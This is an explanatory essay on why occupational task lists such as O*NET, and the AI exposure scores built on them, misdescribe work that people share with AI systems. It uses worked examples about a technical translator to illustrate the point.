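# Why occupational task taxonomies misrepresent hybrid human-AI work

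## Task lists, occupations and hybrid work

An occupational task taxonomy divides the jobs in an economy into occupations and lists the tasks workers do in each one. The best-known example is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers more than 900 occupations. Job seekers use it to find out what an occupation involves. Economists and AI companies use it to estimate how much AI could affect each occupation, based on which of the listed tasks they decide AI can do. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, closely examined 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data in some way.

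That procedure takes the list as given. It runs into difficulty with hybrid work, in which a person and an AI system divide the steps. Hybrid work also includes the instructing, checking and correcting that this division requires.

A translator of technical manuals might give an AI system the source text, a glossary and instructions about tone. The translator then checks the system's draft against the original, corrects a sentence that names the wrong kind of valve, and perhaps rewrites the instructions and runs the chapter again. It is unclear where an official task list would record these hours.

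Some of these activities plausibly fit existing tasks. O*NET's core tasks for translators, which VAView's *Interpreters and Translators* reproduces, include checking translations of technical terms for accuracy and consistency. The reading fits there, although the same words would cover a translator who checks a colleague's work and never uses AI. The repair could count as checking or as translating. Writing the instructions is harder to place, and the closest match may be compiling terminology for use in translations. The list can still account for the time, but it spreads that time over entries written with a different way of working in mind.

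### O*NET and the Standard Occupational Classification

O*NET is built on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the US government's older and simpler list of occupations. The Office of Management and Budget issues the SOC, and the Department of Labor may add more detailed occupations within its categories, according to the department's *Supporting Statement Part A*. The combined list O*NET now uses follows the 2018 SOC. It has 1,016 titles, and O*NET collects data on 923 of them, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

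Translators and interpreters share the O*NET code 27-3091.00. O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* lists job titles including court interpreter, medical interpreter, sign language interpreter and Spanish translator. AI has presumably affected these jobs in different ways, but an occupation-level score is the same for all of them.

The level below the occupation is the task statement, a single sentence about something people in that occupation do. O*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 of them, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. The statement about checking technical terms therefore applies only to translators. If patent lawyers also check translated terms, their list needs a separate statement.

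This was a known weakness of O*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which described every job in terms specific to that job. Critics complained that it had no common language for comparing one with another, as the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) recounts. O*NET keeps the specific sentences and adds a shared vocabulary of work activities, arranged in levels:

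- Detailed work activities are the most specific level. There are 2,087 in O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, the file that sets out the hierarchy.
- Intermediate work activities group the detailed ones. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* has 332, and every detailed activity belongs to exactly one of them.
- General work activities are the broadest level, with 41 headings for all the work in the economy.

Each detailed activity's code contains the codes of the broader activities it belongs to. For example, "Review art or design materials" has the code 4.A.1.a.1.a.1. Dropping the final digit gives the code of its intermediate activity, and dropping the letter before that gives the code of its general activity. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file has 24,087 links between task statements and detailed activities, or roughly a dozen statements per activity.

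The translator's occupation, Interpreters and Translators, is linked to the task statement about checking technical terms, which is linked in turn to activities that other occupations share. Each broader level makes comparison easier but loses detail. The task statement at least shows that the checking concerns translated terms. That may no longer be visible at the level of the 332 activities, and no level separately records whether a person or a machine produced the material being checked.

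O*NET also asks workers about the tasks on their list. Its *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and has three scales, including relevance and importance. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance runs from 1 to 5, which O*NET's questionnaire for work activities labels "Not important" and "Extremely important". A task counts as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more. O*NET calls the rest supplemental. A rating can be based on few responses. In O*NET's example row for survey researchers (19-3022.00), 26 workers supplied the information on a core task about conducting surveys.

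The remaining scale, frequency, has seven steps, which O*NET's *Task Categories* lists from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* that O*NET has no data on how long a task takes each time. To estimate how workers divide their labour among tasks, they converted each step into a number of occurrences per year (260 for "Daily", 780 for "Several times daily", 2,080 for "Hourly or more") and assumed that within an occupation every occurrence takes equally long. On that assumption, the top three tasks account for about 31% of the labour in an occupation on average.

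If that is roughly right, misjudging one or two central tasks can change an occupation's score considerably. The assumption is also less reliable for hybrid work than for most other work. A translator who used to draft a chapter from scratch every day, and now corrects a machine's draft of one every day, could accurately tick the same frequency box as before. The estimated share of labour would stay the same even if the job now took a third of the time. Bouquet and Sheffi test how sensitive their results are to different durations, and acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to long, infrequent work. But a change over time in how long the same task takes is a separate problem, which a frequency scale can't detect.

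### Why economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks

Economists once modelled labour without dividing jobs into tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach, which comes from growth theory, to Robert Solow's work in the 1950s. It uses a single equation to calculate output from capital and labour. A common version is Y = AK^αL^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Workers receive the share 1−α of all income, however much A improves. Later versions dropped that restriction and allowed technology to favour capital over labour. But they still treated labour as one quantity, so they could not show which part of a translator's day a machine takes over.

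Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) described jobs as bundles of tasks. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help them in tasks that need problem-solving or complex communication. An occupation usually includes both kinds. Most research on AI and jobs takes this approach, including *Working with AI*, a study of Microsoft Copilot conversations by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), who trace their method to the 2003 paper.

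The main advantage of analysing tasks rather than whole occupations is that it allows for a machine doing only part of a job. Some forecasters do judge whole occupations, and Putka and colleagues give Frey and Osborne's 2017 study of computerisation as an example. Answering yes or no to whether a machine can do "translation" is misleading when the job also involves resolving disputes over meaning and keeping clients' secrets. The task model also explains why technology can either raise or lower pay. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, wages can rise if technology handles the less expert tasks and demand for specialists grows, but they can fall if it enables more people to do the expert part.

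Splitting jobs into tasks creates a problem when researchers add the tasks back up. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official projections of employment by occupation, combined five published measures into four categories of AI exposure. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, all five measures treat an occupation as a bundle of independent characteristics and leave out bottlenecks and complementarities. But a change in one task can alter the value of another. For example, once a machine drafts a translation of a manual, checking the terms may become the step that decides whether the manual is safe to print. Putka and colleagues make a similar criticism from job analysis, the branch of psychology that studies what jobs require. They argue that a job may not be simply the sum of its parts, and that AI research has mostly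 neglected the dependencies between those parts.

The bundle of tasks that makes up an occupation can change over time. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that the mix of tasks shifted within occupations as computers spread. A typical exposure study, however, uses a task list from a single date. For the measures that BLS combined, those dates range from 2020 to 2024. O*NET revises its lists for a batch of occupations at a time, but an exposure score is still based on the original list until someone recalculates it.

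### Exposure, adoption, automation and augmentation

People use these four words loosely, and many disagreements about AI and jobs are about which of the four a number measures.

An occupation's **exposure** score is the weighted share of its listed tasks that raters, either people or language models, judge AI able to do or to speed up by a set amount. BLS warns that exposure does not imply job loss, productivity gains or any effect on wages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that such measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely automation is and how fast it happens.

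**Adoption** is workers' actual use of AI. The adoption rate for a task or occupation is the share of workers doing it who say they use AI for it. A translator whose clients forbid AI tools for confidentiality reasons has high exposure but no adoption.

Observed exposure lies between the two. It is the share of an occupation's listed tasks that appear in the usage logs of an AI product. This isn't quite the same as adoption, because the usage may come from people outside the occupation. For example, a marketing manager who asks a chatbot to translate an email may add to the evidence that AI does translators' tasks. BLS notes that neither of the usage-based measures it draws on directly shows whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

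**Automation** means that AI does a task with little human input, and **augmentation** means that AI helps a person who stays involved. Putka and colleagues distinguish the two by responsibility, so that an augmenting system leaves people fully responsible for decisions, while an automating system chooses the next step and carries it out without human approval.

By that test the translator's work is augmentation, since nothing reaches the client without a human decision. But the machine may have written nine-tenths of the words, and a client who sets the fee may disagree. Tomlinson and colleagues partly address this difficulty by classifying each conversation twice, once for what the user is trying to accomplish and once for what the AI does. When someone asks for help wording a difficult paragraph, the user's goal is to write and the AI's action may be to advise. When someone pastes in a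 page and asks for it in German, the goal and the action are both translation. Using two labels improves the classification of hybrid work, but it still doesn't capture what the person does after the conversation ends, which is when the translator does most of the checking.

### Three ways AI changes the list

AI can perform some of a job's tasks, but it can also create tasks, merge them, or change who does which part.

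A new task is something workers do that was not part of the occupation when its task list was written. Writing and maintaining the instructions for a translation system may be one. Drones have already brought new tasks, which O*NET identified for 55 occupations in a single release.

Tasks merge when steps that used to be separate become one. Translators once looked up terms, drafted, and checked for consistency across a manual in distinct stages. With a machine draft, a translator may do what remains of all three in a single reading. Merging is one form of re-bundling, which also includes changes in how tasks are grouped into jobs.

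AI can also leave every task in place but change how much of each one a person does. The translator used to write the first version, and now the system writes it and the translator approves it. Each sentence on the official list remains true of the job, because the job still includes translating the text and checking the terms.

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight and AI can do four of them, so its exposure score is 40%. If AI creates two more tasks that only people can do, a recount gives four out of twelve, or 33%. If the four exposed tasks merge into one, the list shrinks to seven and the score becomes 14% or zero, depending on whether a rater thinks AI can do the merged task without help. If AI takes over the drafting in four tasks and the worker does the checking, the list stays the same and a rater may well give 40%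 again, even though the worker spends the day quite differently.

In all three cases the published score is still 40%, because it was computed from the old list. How well that score describes a job whose tasks have changed depends partly on what the score is used for. BLS uses its measures only to compare occupations, and a ranking can still be right when the scores are far off, if the lists have become outdated in similar ways. An estimate of the hours AI will save, or of the jobs it will remove, also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

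## How O*NET task lists are written and how they fall behind

O*NET's task lists come from a survey that has run continuously since June 2001. The survey's design determines which tasks get onto an occupation's list and how old the list is when someone uses it to compute an exposure score.

### Who writes and rates the tasks

Occupation analysts supplied the first entries in the O*NET database, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, a guide from the Oregon Employment Department. O*NET has since updated those entries by surveying workers in each occupation, as well as experts, who may know the work from supervising or teaching it. To find workers, O*NET samples firms and then picks employees at random within them, as Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi explain in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (2026).

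Each worker gets a questionnaire listing O*NET's existing task statements for the occupation. The worker rates each task for relevance, frequency and importance, and can write in any that are missing.

Fewer firms and workers reply to O*NET's surveys than used to. O*NET has responded by contacting more businesses and relying more on experts, and it has proposed experiments with incentives. The shift towards experts could matter for hybrid work, because an expert who last worked as a translator ten years ago may not know how the job has changed for translators who now correct machine drafts every day.

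Expert ratings can come from small groups too. In O*NET's file, one task for human factors engineers, about collecting data by watching people work, is dated August 2024 and has ratings from 20 experts. Putka and colleagues report that O*NET's occupations cover more than 57,000 jobs, or roughly 60 per occupation, so 20 experts can't include one person from each job in a typical occupation.

With samples this small, one answer can decide whether a task passes the 67% relevance threshold for core tasks. If 14 of 20 people say they do the task, its relevance is 70% and it can count as core, but if only 13 say so, its relevance is 65% and it becomes supplemental.

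### How a write-in becomes an emerging task

In O*NET, an "emerging task" is a new or revised task statement proposed for future surveys. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET finds them. Analysts start from workers' write-ins and experts' suggestions and decide whether the occupation needs a new statement. Language-processing software now handles some of the review steps, so the team can review more material. A new statement then goes into later surveys, where respondents rate it like any other.

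New work therefore has to wait for at least two surveys of its occupation. The first has to take place while the work exists, and the new task statement has no ratings until a later survey collects them.

Write-ins probably also pick up new activities more reliably than a new division of labour within an existing activity, because people write in a task when they notice that it isn't on the questionnaire. An aerial photographer who has started flying drones will notice, but a translator who has started correcting machine drafts may decide that the statements about translating and checking terms cover it, and write nothing.

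Analysts also draw on research into new technologies and on information from professional associations to write the proposed statements. These are in a separate file, O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, which has 338 rows in release 31.0, less than 2% of the number of statements in the main file. Anyone who downloads only the main file will miss them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of which tasks AI agents could automate or support, started from the main file and removed any statement without a core or supplemental label. That step would probably also have removed any recent addition that workers had not yet rated.

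O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* used to include a column showing how many workers had written in each task. O*NET removed it in release 29.0, so readers can no longer see whether one person or a dozen proposed a task.

In release 30.3, O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* had 328 rows. Singulariki's *Where work is changing*, a website that republishes part of it, counts 275 new tasks and 53 revisions across 235 occupations. It quotes 54 of the statements, all from occupations with at least two new tasks. Six of those 54 mention drones and none mentions AI. Some of the other 274 may mention AI, but translators, software developers and lawyers are all missing from the site's full list of occupations, which makes this less likely.

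### How old the lists are

O*NET dates every task statement, so anyone can look up an entry's age. The pace of updates gives a rough average. O*NET reports that release 31.0 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, while the release that followed 29.3 brought them for only 78. Assuming one main update a year, covering all 923 occupations would take four and a half years at the faster rate and almost twelve at the slower one. The ratings for a typical occupation would then be about two to six years old.

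Some are older than that. By May 2023, after 22 years of surveys, O*NET had fully updated 853 occupations, 738 of them more than once. The other 115 had been fully updated only once, and another 70 occupations had received only a partial update, although some of the occupations in these two groups are recent additions to the classification.

For most occupations, an O*NET update seems to mean new ratings of much the same task statements, so a recent date doesn't mean that the list itself is new. Release 31.0 updated task ratings in 205 occupations but emerging tasks in only 49. The main file had 18,796 statements in release 29.2 and only 42 more in release 31.0, though additions and deletions may partly cancel out in that figure.

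### TaskNet: building the list from interviews

In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built a task list from workers' descriptions of what they did, rather than showing workers an existing list and asking what was missing.

The study covered six occupations. An interview system collected 2,726 task reports from 132 workers, about 20 each, then standardized and combined them into 202 task statements. Analysts from the O*NET Center accepted the statements, but Nordqvist notes in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026) that acceptance doesn't mean all of them have entered the public database. Another 318 workers then gave 7,923 ratings of the tasks' relevance and importance, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

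Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The remaining 65 presumably said much the same as O*NET already did. The researchers also checked both lists against accounts of the work that they had not used to build TaskNet:

| | TaskNet | O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements for the six occupations | 202 | 118 |
| Share of tasks covered in other workers' reports | 89% | 79% |
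| Share of activities covered in job postings | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The gap of ten percentage points in workers' reports is the main evidence that the official lists are incomplete. It is smaller than one might expect from 79 missing tasks. O*NET's much shorter lists already covered almost four-fifths of what these workers reported, so many of the additions must be rare tasks or finer distinctions within work that O*NET describes broadly. A list with 70% more statements should also cover more anyway.

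The job postings are a harder test because employers wrote them for their own reasons, and on them the gap is only 2.3 points. The held-out reports may resemble the reports TaskNet came from, which would give it an advantage on those reports. Or postings may be a poor record of daily work and leave out the same things O*NET does. The figures fit either explanation, and both could be partly right.

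TaskNet also had no match for about 30 of O*NET's 118 tasks, a quarter of the list. With 22 interviews per occupation, the researchers may not have met anyone who does them, but some could be tasks that people no longer do. Obsolete tasks affect an exposure score as much as missing ones do, because they still count towards the total.

When the researchers recalculated AI exposure with the new lists, some estimates went up and others went down. Adding a missing task raises an occupation's score if AI can do the task and lowers it if AI can't. A uniform adjustment, such as subtracting a few points from every published score, therefore can't correct for incomplete lists.

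### New tasks and tasks that were always missing

A task can be absent from O*NET because it didn't exist when someone wrote the list, or because the writer left it out. TaskNet's 79 additions could include both kinds.

A few of the statements describe work that clearly changed because of AI. EconoTimes cites a research post by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, which attributes five new or reshaped tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Almost nobody reviewed AI-generated contracts ten years ago. If those five tasks are among the 137 new or refined statements, they make up less than 4% of them.

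The rest are harder to date. The researchers compared one round of interviews with one release of O*NET, which shows that a task is missing today but not when people started doing it. AI may also have affected more than five of the tasks, since its effect may not show in their wording. For example, a lawyer might now spend twice as long explaining documents to clients because software drafts them, so an old task takes up more of the job. To separate the two kinds properly, the researchers would have to ask workers when they began doing each task, or repeat the interviews in a few years.

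O*NET's own file of emerging tasks has the same problem, because "new" there means new to O*NET. Singulariki presents these tasks as a record of jobs whose content is changing. Shampooers have the most new tasks, with five, including restocking shampoo and laundering and folding the towels used to dry customers' hair. The new tasks for animal control workers include picking up dead animals from roads. Workers in both jobs were surely doing all of this long before O*NET listed it.

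If a task list omits existing work, an exposure score based on it is wrong from the start, but one thorough survey could correct the error. Work that AI creates makes the score steadily worse, so correcting for it takes repeated surveys. So far, the evidence from TaskNet and the emerging-tasks file points more to omissions. This suggests that the lists' age doesn't cause most of their faults, although six occupations are too few to settle the question.

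### The case for revising slowly

A list that changed every few months would pick up some tasks that don't last. Writing elaborate prompts, for example, may be a large part of a translator's week for two years and then disappear as the systems improve. A slow process with several rounds of review is less likely to add such a task to the occupation's permanent record. The reviews also mean that a statement has to make sense to people other than the worker who suggested it.

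A shared list also makes studies comparable. If two teams using the same tasks reach different exposure scores for translators, they must disagree about AI or about how to add up the tasks. With separate lists, the scores might differ only because the teams disagree about what translators do.

Outside research, job seekers, state workforce boards and colleges rely on O*NET to plan training. Such users can take decades to switch systems. Federal regulations still cite O*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, 23 times, including in rules on disability claims and immigration.

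Changes in the classification system also make it hard to measure changes in the work. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares the tasks in the 1977 edition of the Dictionary with those in O*NET's 2018 release. The older source yields 114,873 task observations from 12,374 detailed occupations, and the newer one 20,024 from 974. Most of this drop reflects coarser detail rather than lost tasks. The two systems don't share task identifiers or wording, so the researchers had to build a network linking statements with similar meanings, including cases where one old statement corresponds to several new ones. They could follow 302 broader occupations across both sources.

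Comparability is a good reason to preserve old task lists, but a weaker reason to leave the current one out of date. Researchers still use old releases, as this comparison does, so O*NET could revise faster and keep the old lists available for comparison. The main difficulty is that faster revision takes more surveys, and people are already less willing to answer the existing ones.

### What successive releases can show

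Researchers can compare O*NET releases to look for changes within each occupation. Cantarella and colleagues did this for 2011 to 2025, but they tracked O*NET's ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge each occupation requires, not its task lists. They group these three together as human capabilities.

O*NET rates how important each capability is to an occupation and what level of it the job demands. The researchers weighted the level by the importance to get a single measure of required proficiency. They then made two estimates of how exposed each capability is to AI. For the first, they took 383 tests of AI models, recorded how the best scores rose between 2023 and 2025, and matched each test to the capabilities whose descriptions most resembled it. For the second, they tracked how much attention different areas of AI had received in research and the news.

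The researchers found that, within an occupation, required proficiency tended to rise for the capabilities most exposed to AI, but that occupations with more overall exposure came to require a narrower range of capabilities. They conclude that AI is making jobs more specialized and less varied.

This finding would fit a translator who needs a sharper eye for errors and fewer of the other skills the job once required. But it can't show that this happened, because capability ratings don't record which steps a person does and which a machine does. The findings are also associations, and the timing makes them hard to attribute to generative AI. The test scores begin in 2023, when most of the period covered by the O*NET data was over. If O*NET last surveyed an occupation in 2021, its entry in the 2025 release can't reflect any effect of ChatGPT on the job. If O*NET surveyed it in 2014 and again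 in 2024, the whole decade of change appears at once in the later release.

There is a more general problem with reading the releases as a history of work. A rating can change for at least three reasons:

measured change = change in the work + change in who answered + sampling error

Analysts supplied O*NET's earliest entries, workers' answers later replaced many of them, and O*NET now relies more on experts. If experts think a task is more important than workers do, its rating will rise when O*NET switches from workers to experts, even if the job hasn't changed.

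Sampling error can be large too. Suppose 67% of the people in an occupation do a task, and O*NET surveys 20 of them at random. The standard error of the result is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 20), or about 10.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such surveys, it is about 15 points. The task's measured relevance would have to change by roughly 29 points before a researcher could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Averaging over hundreds of occupations, as Cantarella and colleagues do, makes this problem much less serious, but it is still a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single changed entry for translators.

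A change can also appear in O*NET because the program searched for it. Release 29.3 added drone tasks to 55 occupations using a new source that combined AI with subject-matter experts, even though drones did not reach all those occupations in the same few months.

Each task statement has a date and a source, so researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing only entries that O*NET has surveyed twice, with the same kind of respondent both times. That would leave a smaller but more trustworthy set of occupations.

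### What O*NET's reviewers proposed in 2026

Putka and colleagues wrote their June 2026 review to advise O*NET on producing its own measures of AI's impact. They recommend 16 indices, in four groups of four:

- Performance determinants are what a person needs in order to do the job well, such as knowledge, skills and abilities.
- Task performance concerns the tasks that belong to the job itself.
- Contextual performance is behaviour that helps a workplace function without being anyone's listed task, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind.
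- Overall job performance treats the job as a whole.

Most exposure studies cover only one of these areas, so the proposal is considerably broader than existing studies. But it would mainly re-score the occupations and leave the task lists unchanged. If no task statement for translators mentions correcting a machine's draft, an index of task performance can't include a rating for that work.

The indices for overall performance could partly avoid this problem. Someone judging the whole job can take into account work that no statement describes and how the tasks depend on each other. But a single judgement about translators doesn't show which part of their work has changed, and the judge has to know what translators do now. The review discusses the limits of experts' judgements about AI and the quality of the occupational information that goes into such measures.

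Putka and colleagues also plan for updating the ratings over time and for testing their reliability, which usually means checking whether different raters agree. Those tests are worth doing, but they wouldn't reveal that an important task is missing from the list, because raters can agree perfectly about the tasks they are given.

Repairing the lists would take something more like TaskNet. O*NET is already connected to that work through Phil Lewis of the National Center for O*NET Development, who co-authored *TaskNet*, the June 2026 review and the 2025 report on emerging tasks. The Department of Labor also asked the public in June 2026 how it should modernize O*NET. The National Career Development Association (NCDA), which publicized the request, urged the department in its reply to preserve transparency, accessibility and public trust as it modernizes O*NET (NCDA, 2026).

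TaskNet's method would be hard to scale to all 923 O*NET occupations. At 22 interviews and 53 raters per occupation, it would take about 20,000 interviews and 49,000 raters. An automated interviewer could make the interviews affordable, but O*NET would still have to persuade all those people to take part, and do it again every few years.

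## How an exposure score is computed from a fixed list

The most widely cited scores for exposure to language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which took 19,265 task statements from O*NET, labelled each by how much AI could speed it up, and averaged the labels within each occupation. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research group Cohere Labs, found government, academic and industry studies that still used these scores in 2026.

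The calculation is a weighted average over the tasks on an occupation's list:

exposure score = Σ (weight of task × rating of task)

A score can be wrong because of the ratings, the weights or the list itself, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

### The 50% test

Raters judge whether access to a language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without lowering its quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. There are four classes:

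- E0, no exposure: neither a language model nor software built on one would halve the time at equal quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time by itself.
- E2, exposure through software: the chatbot isn't enough, but additional software built on the model could halve the time.
- E3, exposure through images: halving the time also requires a system that can handle images. Eloundou and colleagues merge this class with E2 in their analysis.

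*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) calls its 50% threshold for time savings somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it because annotators would find it easy to interpret, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than their estimates. A British index, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), uses 25% instead. It also weights tasks by the importance each surveyed worker gave them, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores.

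The threshold matters a lot for hybrid work. Suppose a translator needs four hours to translate a chapter from scratch. If a machine supplies a draft and correcting it takes 1.75 hours, the saving is 56% and the task is E1. If correcting it takes 2.5 hours, the saving is 38%, and the task fails the 50% test but passes the British test. The label therefore depends on how long correcting the draft takes, which the rater has to guess because O*NET has no data on it.

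Eloundou and colleagues did not rigorously study disagreements between their human raters and GPT-4, but they noticed a few kinds of work that both tended to have trouble rating. One was work where regulation or custom calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy. Another was work such as meetings and negotiations, where using AI would require several people to change their habits.

The human raters also had less information than GPT-4, which labelled every task together with its occupation. The people mostly labelled detailed work activities, which several occupations share, and usually couldn't see which occupations these were. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques at a counter and online merchants who email customers to confirm an order. A single label is bound to be wrong for one of them. The researchers collected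 extra labels where disagreements were large.

### From labels to three totals

A core task gets twice the weight of a supplemental one, and the weights within an occupation sum to 1. Write w for a task's weight. Let E1 equal 1 if the task has direct exposure and 0 otherwise, and let E2 equal 1 if it needs extra software or image capabilities and 0 otherwise. The three totals are:

α = Σ w × E1

β = Σ w × (E1 + 0.5 × E2)

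ζ = Σ w × (E1 + E2)

Eloundou and colleagues treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. They mostly report β, the midpoint between the two. It gives tasks that need extra software half credit because somebody would first have to invest in building and installing that software.

Here is an invented occupation, a translator of technical manuals with six tasks:

| Task | Type | Label | Weight |
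|---|---|---|---|
| Translate manuals | Core | E1 | 0.2 |
| Check technical terms | Core | E2 | 0.2 |
| Ask engineers about unclear passages | Core | E0 | 0.2 |
| Compile glossaries | Core | E1 | 0.2 |
| Check the labels on diagrams | Supplemental | E3, counted as E2 | 0.1 |
| Interpret for visiting clients | Supplemental | E0 | 0.1 |

The E1 tasks have a combined weight of 0.4 and the E2 tasks a combined weight of 0.3. So:

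α = 0.4

β = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

ζ = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

The job is 40%, 55% or 70% exposed, depending on how much credit the software gets.

The same choice changes the results for the whole economy. Based on the human labels, with all tasks weighted equally, 2.3% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed under α, 21.6% under β and 47.3% under ζ. The study's best-known results, which use β, are that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

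### Scores from abilities and patents

Two other well-known indices don't use estimates of time savings. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI's capabilities to the abilities O*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities closely related to those capabilities. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with the text of task statements, so a task scores high if many patents describe something similar.

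Webb's method benefits from using a record that inventors made for their own purposes. But a patent doesn't show that an invention works well enough for anyone to use it. Felten's index avoids task statements, although its ability ratings still describe each job as people did it when O*NET collected the ratings.

All three methods treat the work inside an occupation as fixed while AI improves. In the two that use task statements, the set of tasks and the boundaries between them stay the same. Webb's method could find a patent for software that helps people correct machine translations, but if translators have no task statement about that work, the patent can only match the nearest existing statement.

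Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and that a list may leave out skills people need but rarely state. They also noted that some tasks contain smaller ones that are easier to automate, and that some must be finished before others can start. They wrote that if the breakdown doesn't represent how most work gets done, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

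### What happens when the rater changes

Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 80.8% of labels when the only question was whether a task was E1. Chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, because both put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 for ζ, so the labels matched less closely on whether a chatbot was enough by itself than on whether AI could help at all.

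Raters agreed more closely on scores for whole occupations than for single tasks. This makes sense if the mistakes are random, because averaging lets a task rated too high offset another rated too low. Averaging doesn't help if one rater consistently rates tasks higher than the other.

There is now good evidence that language models differ in exactly this way. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the 2023 rubric to the same tasks with three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%. (Yin describes the same two figures as shares of occupations in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates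 of AI job risk* (2026), but the working paper's reference to mean exposure fits the university's version better.)

GPT-4's average for α in 2023 was also 14%. If the low figure is GPT-4's, part of the gap may arise because newer models apply the old rubric to a more capable AI. That would be a different problem from raters disagreeing about the same technology. This explanation also wouldn't easily account for why Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, since the two models are about the same age.

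Lund and colleagues report that disagreements were largest for supervisors and for occupations that combine cognitive and physical work, while ratings for purely physical and purely linguistic work were more stable. They argue that judgement, relationships and unwritten knowledge matter most in the occupations with unstable ratings, and that dividing a job into tasks works worst there. That is plausible, though a simpler explanation could be that the statements for these jobs are vaguer. Either way, scores for hybrid work may also be unreliable, since directing and checking an AI system is similar to supervision.

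*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found closer agreement between models. It used Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 to score occupations with a different rubric, which first screens out tasks that are physically infeasible for AI. The mean scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Newer models may have converged, or screening for physical feasibility first may leave less room for interpretation.

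However, exposure measures seem to agree partly because they agree on which work is physical. The new scores had a correlation of over 0.91 with the 2023 β scores, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among tasks that passed the physical screen. Some disagreement is to be expected because the two measures have different aims. But the lower correlation is more relevant to hybrid work with language models, which mostly involves tasks that pass the screen.

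### How much each task should count

The two-to-one weighting gives every core task the same weight. Eloundou and colleagues mention that ignoring differences in importance has the odd result of making barbers look fairly exposed. Presumably a barber's list includes record-keeping and ordering supplies, which count for too much relative to cutting hair. The researchers also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, and their overall findings did not change significantly. Weighting errors may largely cancel out across the economy but still be serious for a particular job.

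Bouquet and Sheffi estimate task shares from O*NET's frequency data to replace such weights. For each task, they multiply the share of workers who do it by the average number of times a year those workers do it. They then divide the result by the occupation's total to get the task's share.

Farm labor contractors, for example, have seven tasks. Equal weighting would give each task 14.3% of the weight. Weighting by frequency gives supervising workers 24.1% and taking them to work sites only 5.9%. Paying wages, probably the easiest of the seven to automate, gets 17.5%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Its true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, even if the method is otherwise right.

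The assumption that every occurrence takes equally long can distort these shares. Suppose the invented translator's year looks like this:

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate manuals | 260 | 4 | 1,040 |
| Check technical terms | 260 | 2 | 520 |
| Ask engineers about unclear passages | 780 | 1/6 | 130 |
| Compile glossaries | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Check the labels on diagrams | 24 | 1 | 24 |
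| Interpret for visiting clients | 4 | 5 | 20 |

With the labels unchanged, β is 50% if all tasks count equally and 55% with the core and supplemental weights. Weighting by frequency lowers it to 32%, because a ten-minute message to an engineer counts as much as a morning of translating. Weighting by hours raises it to 76%.

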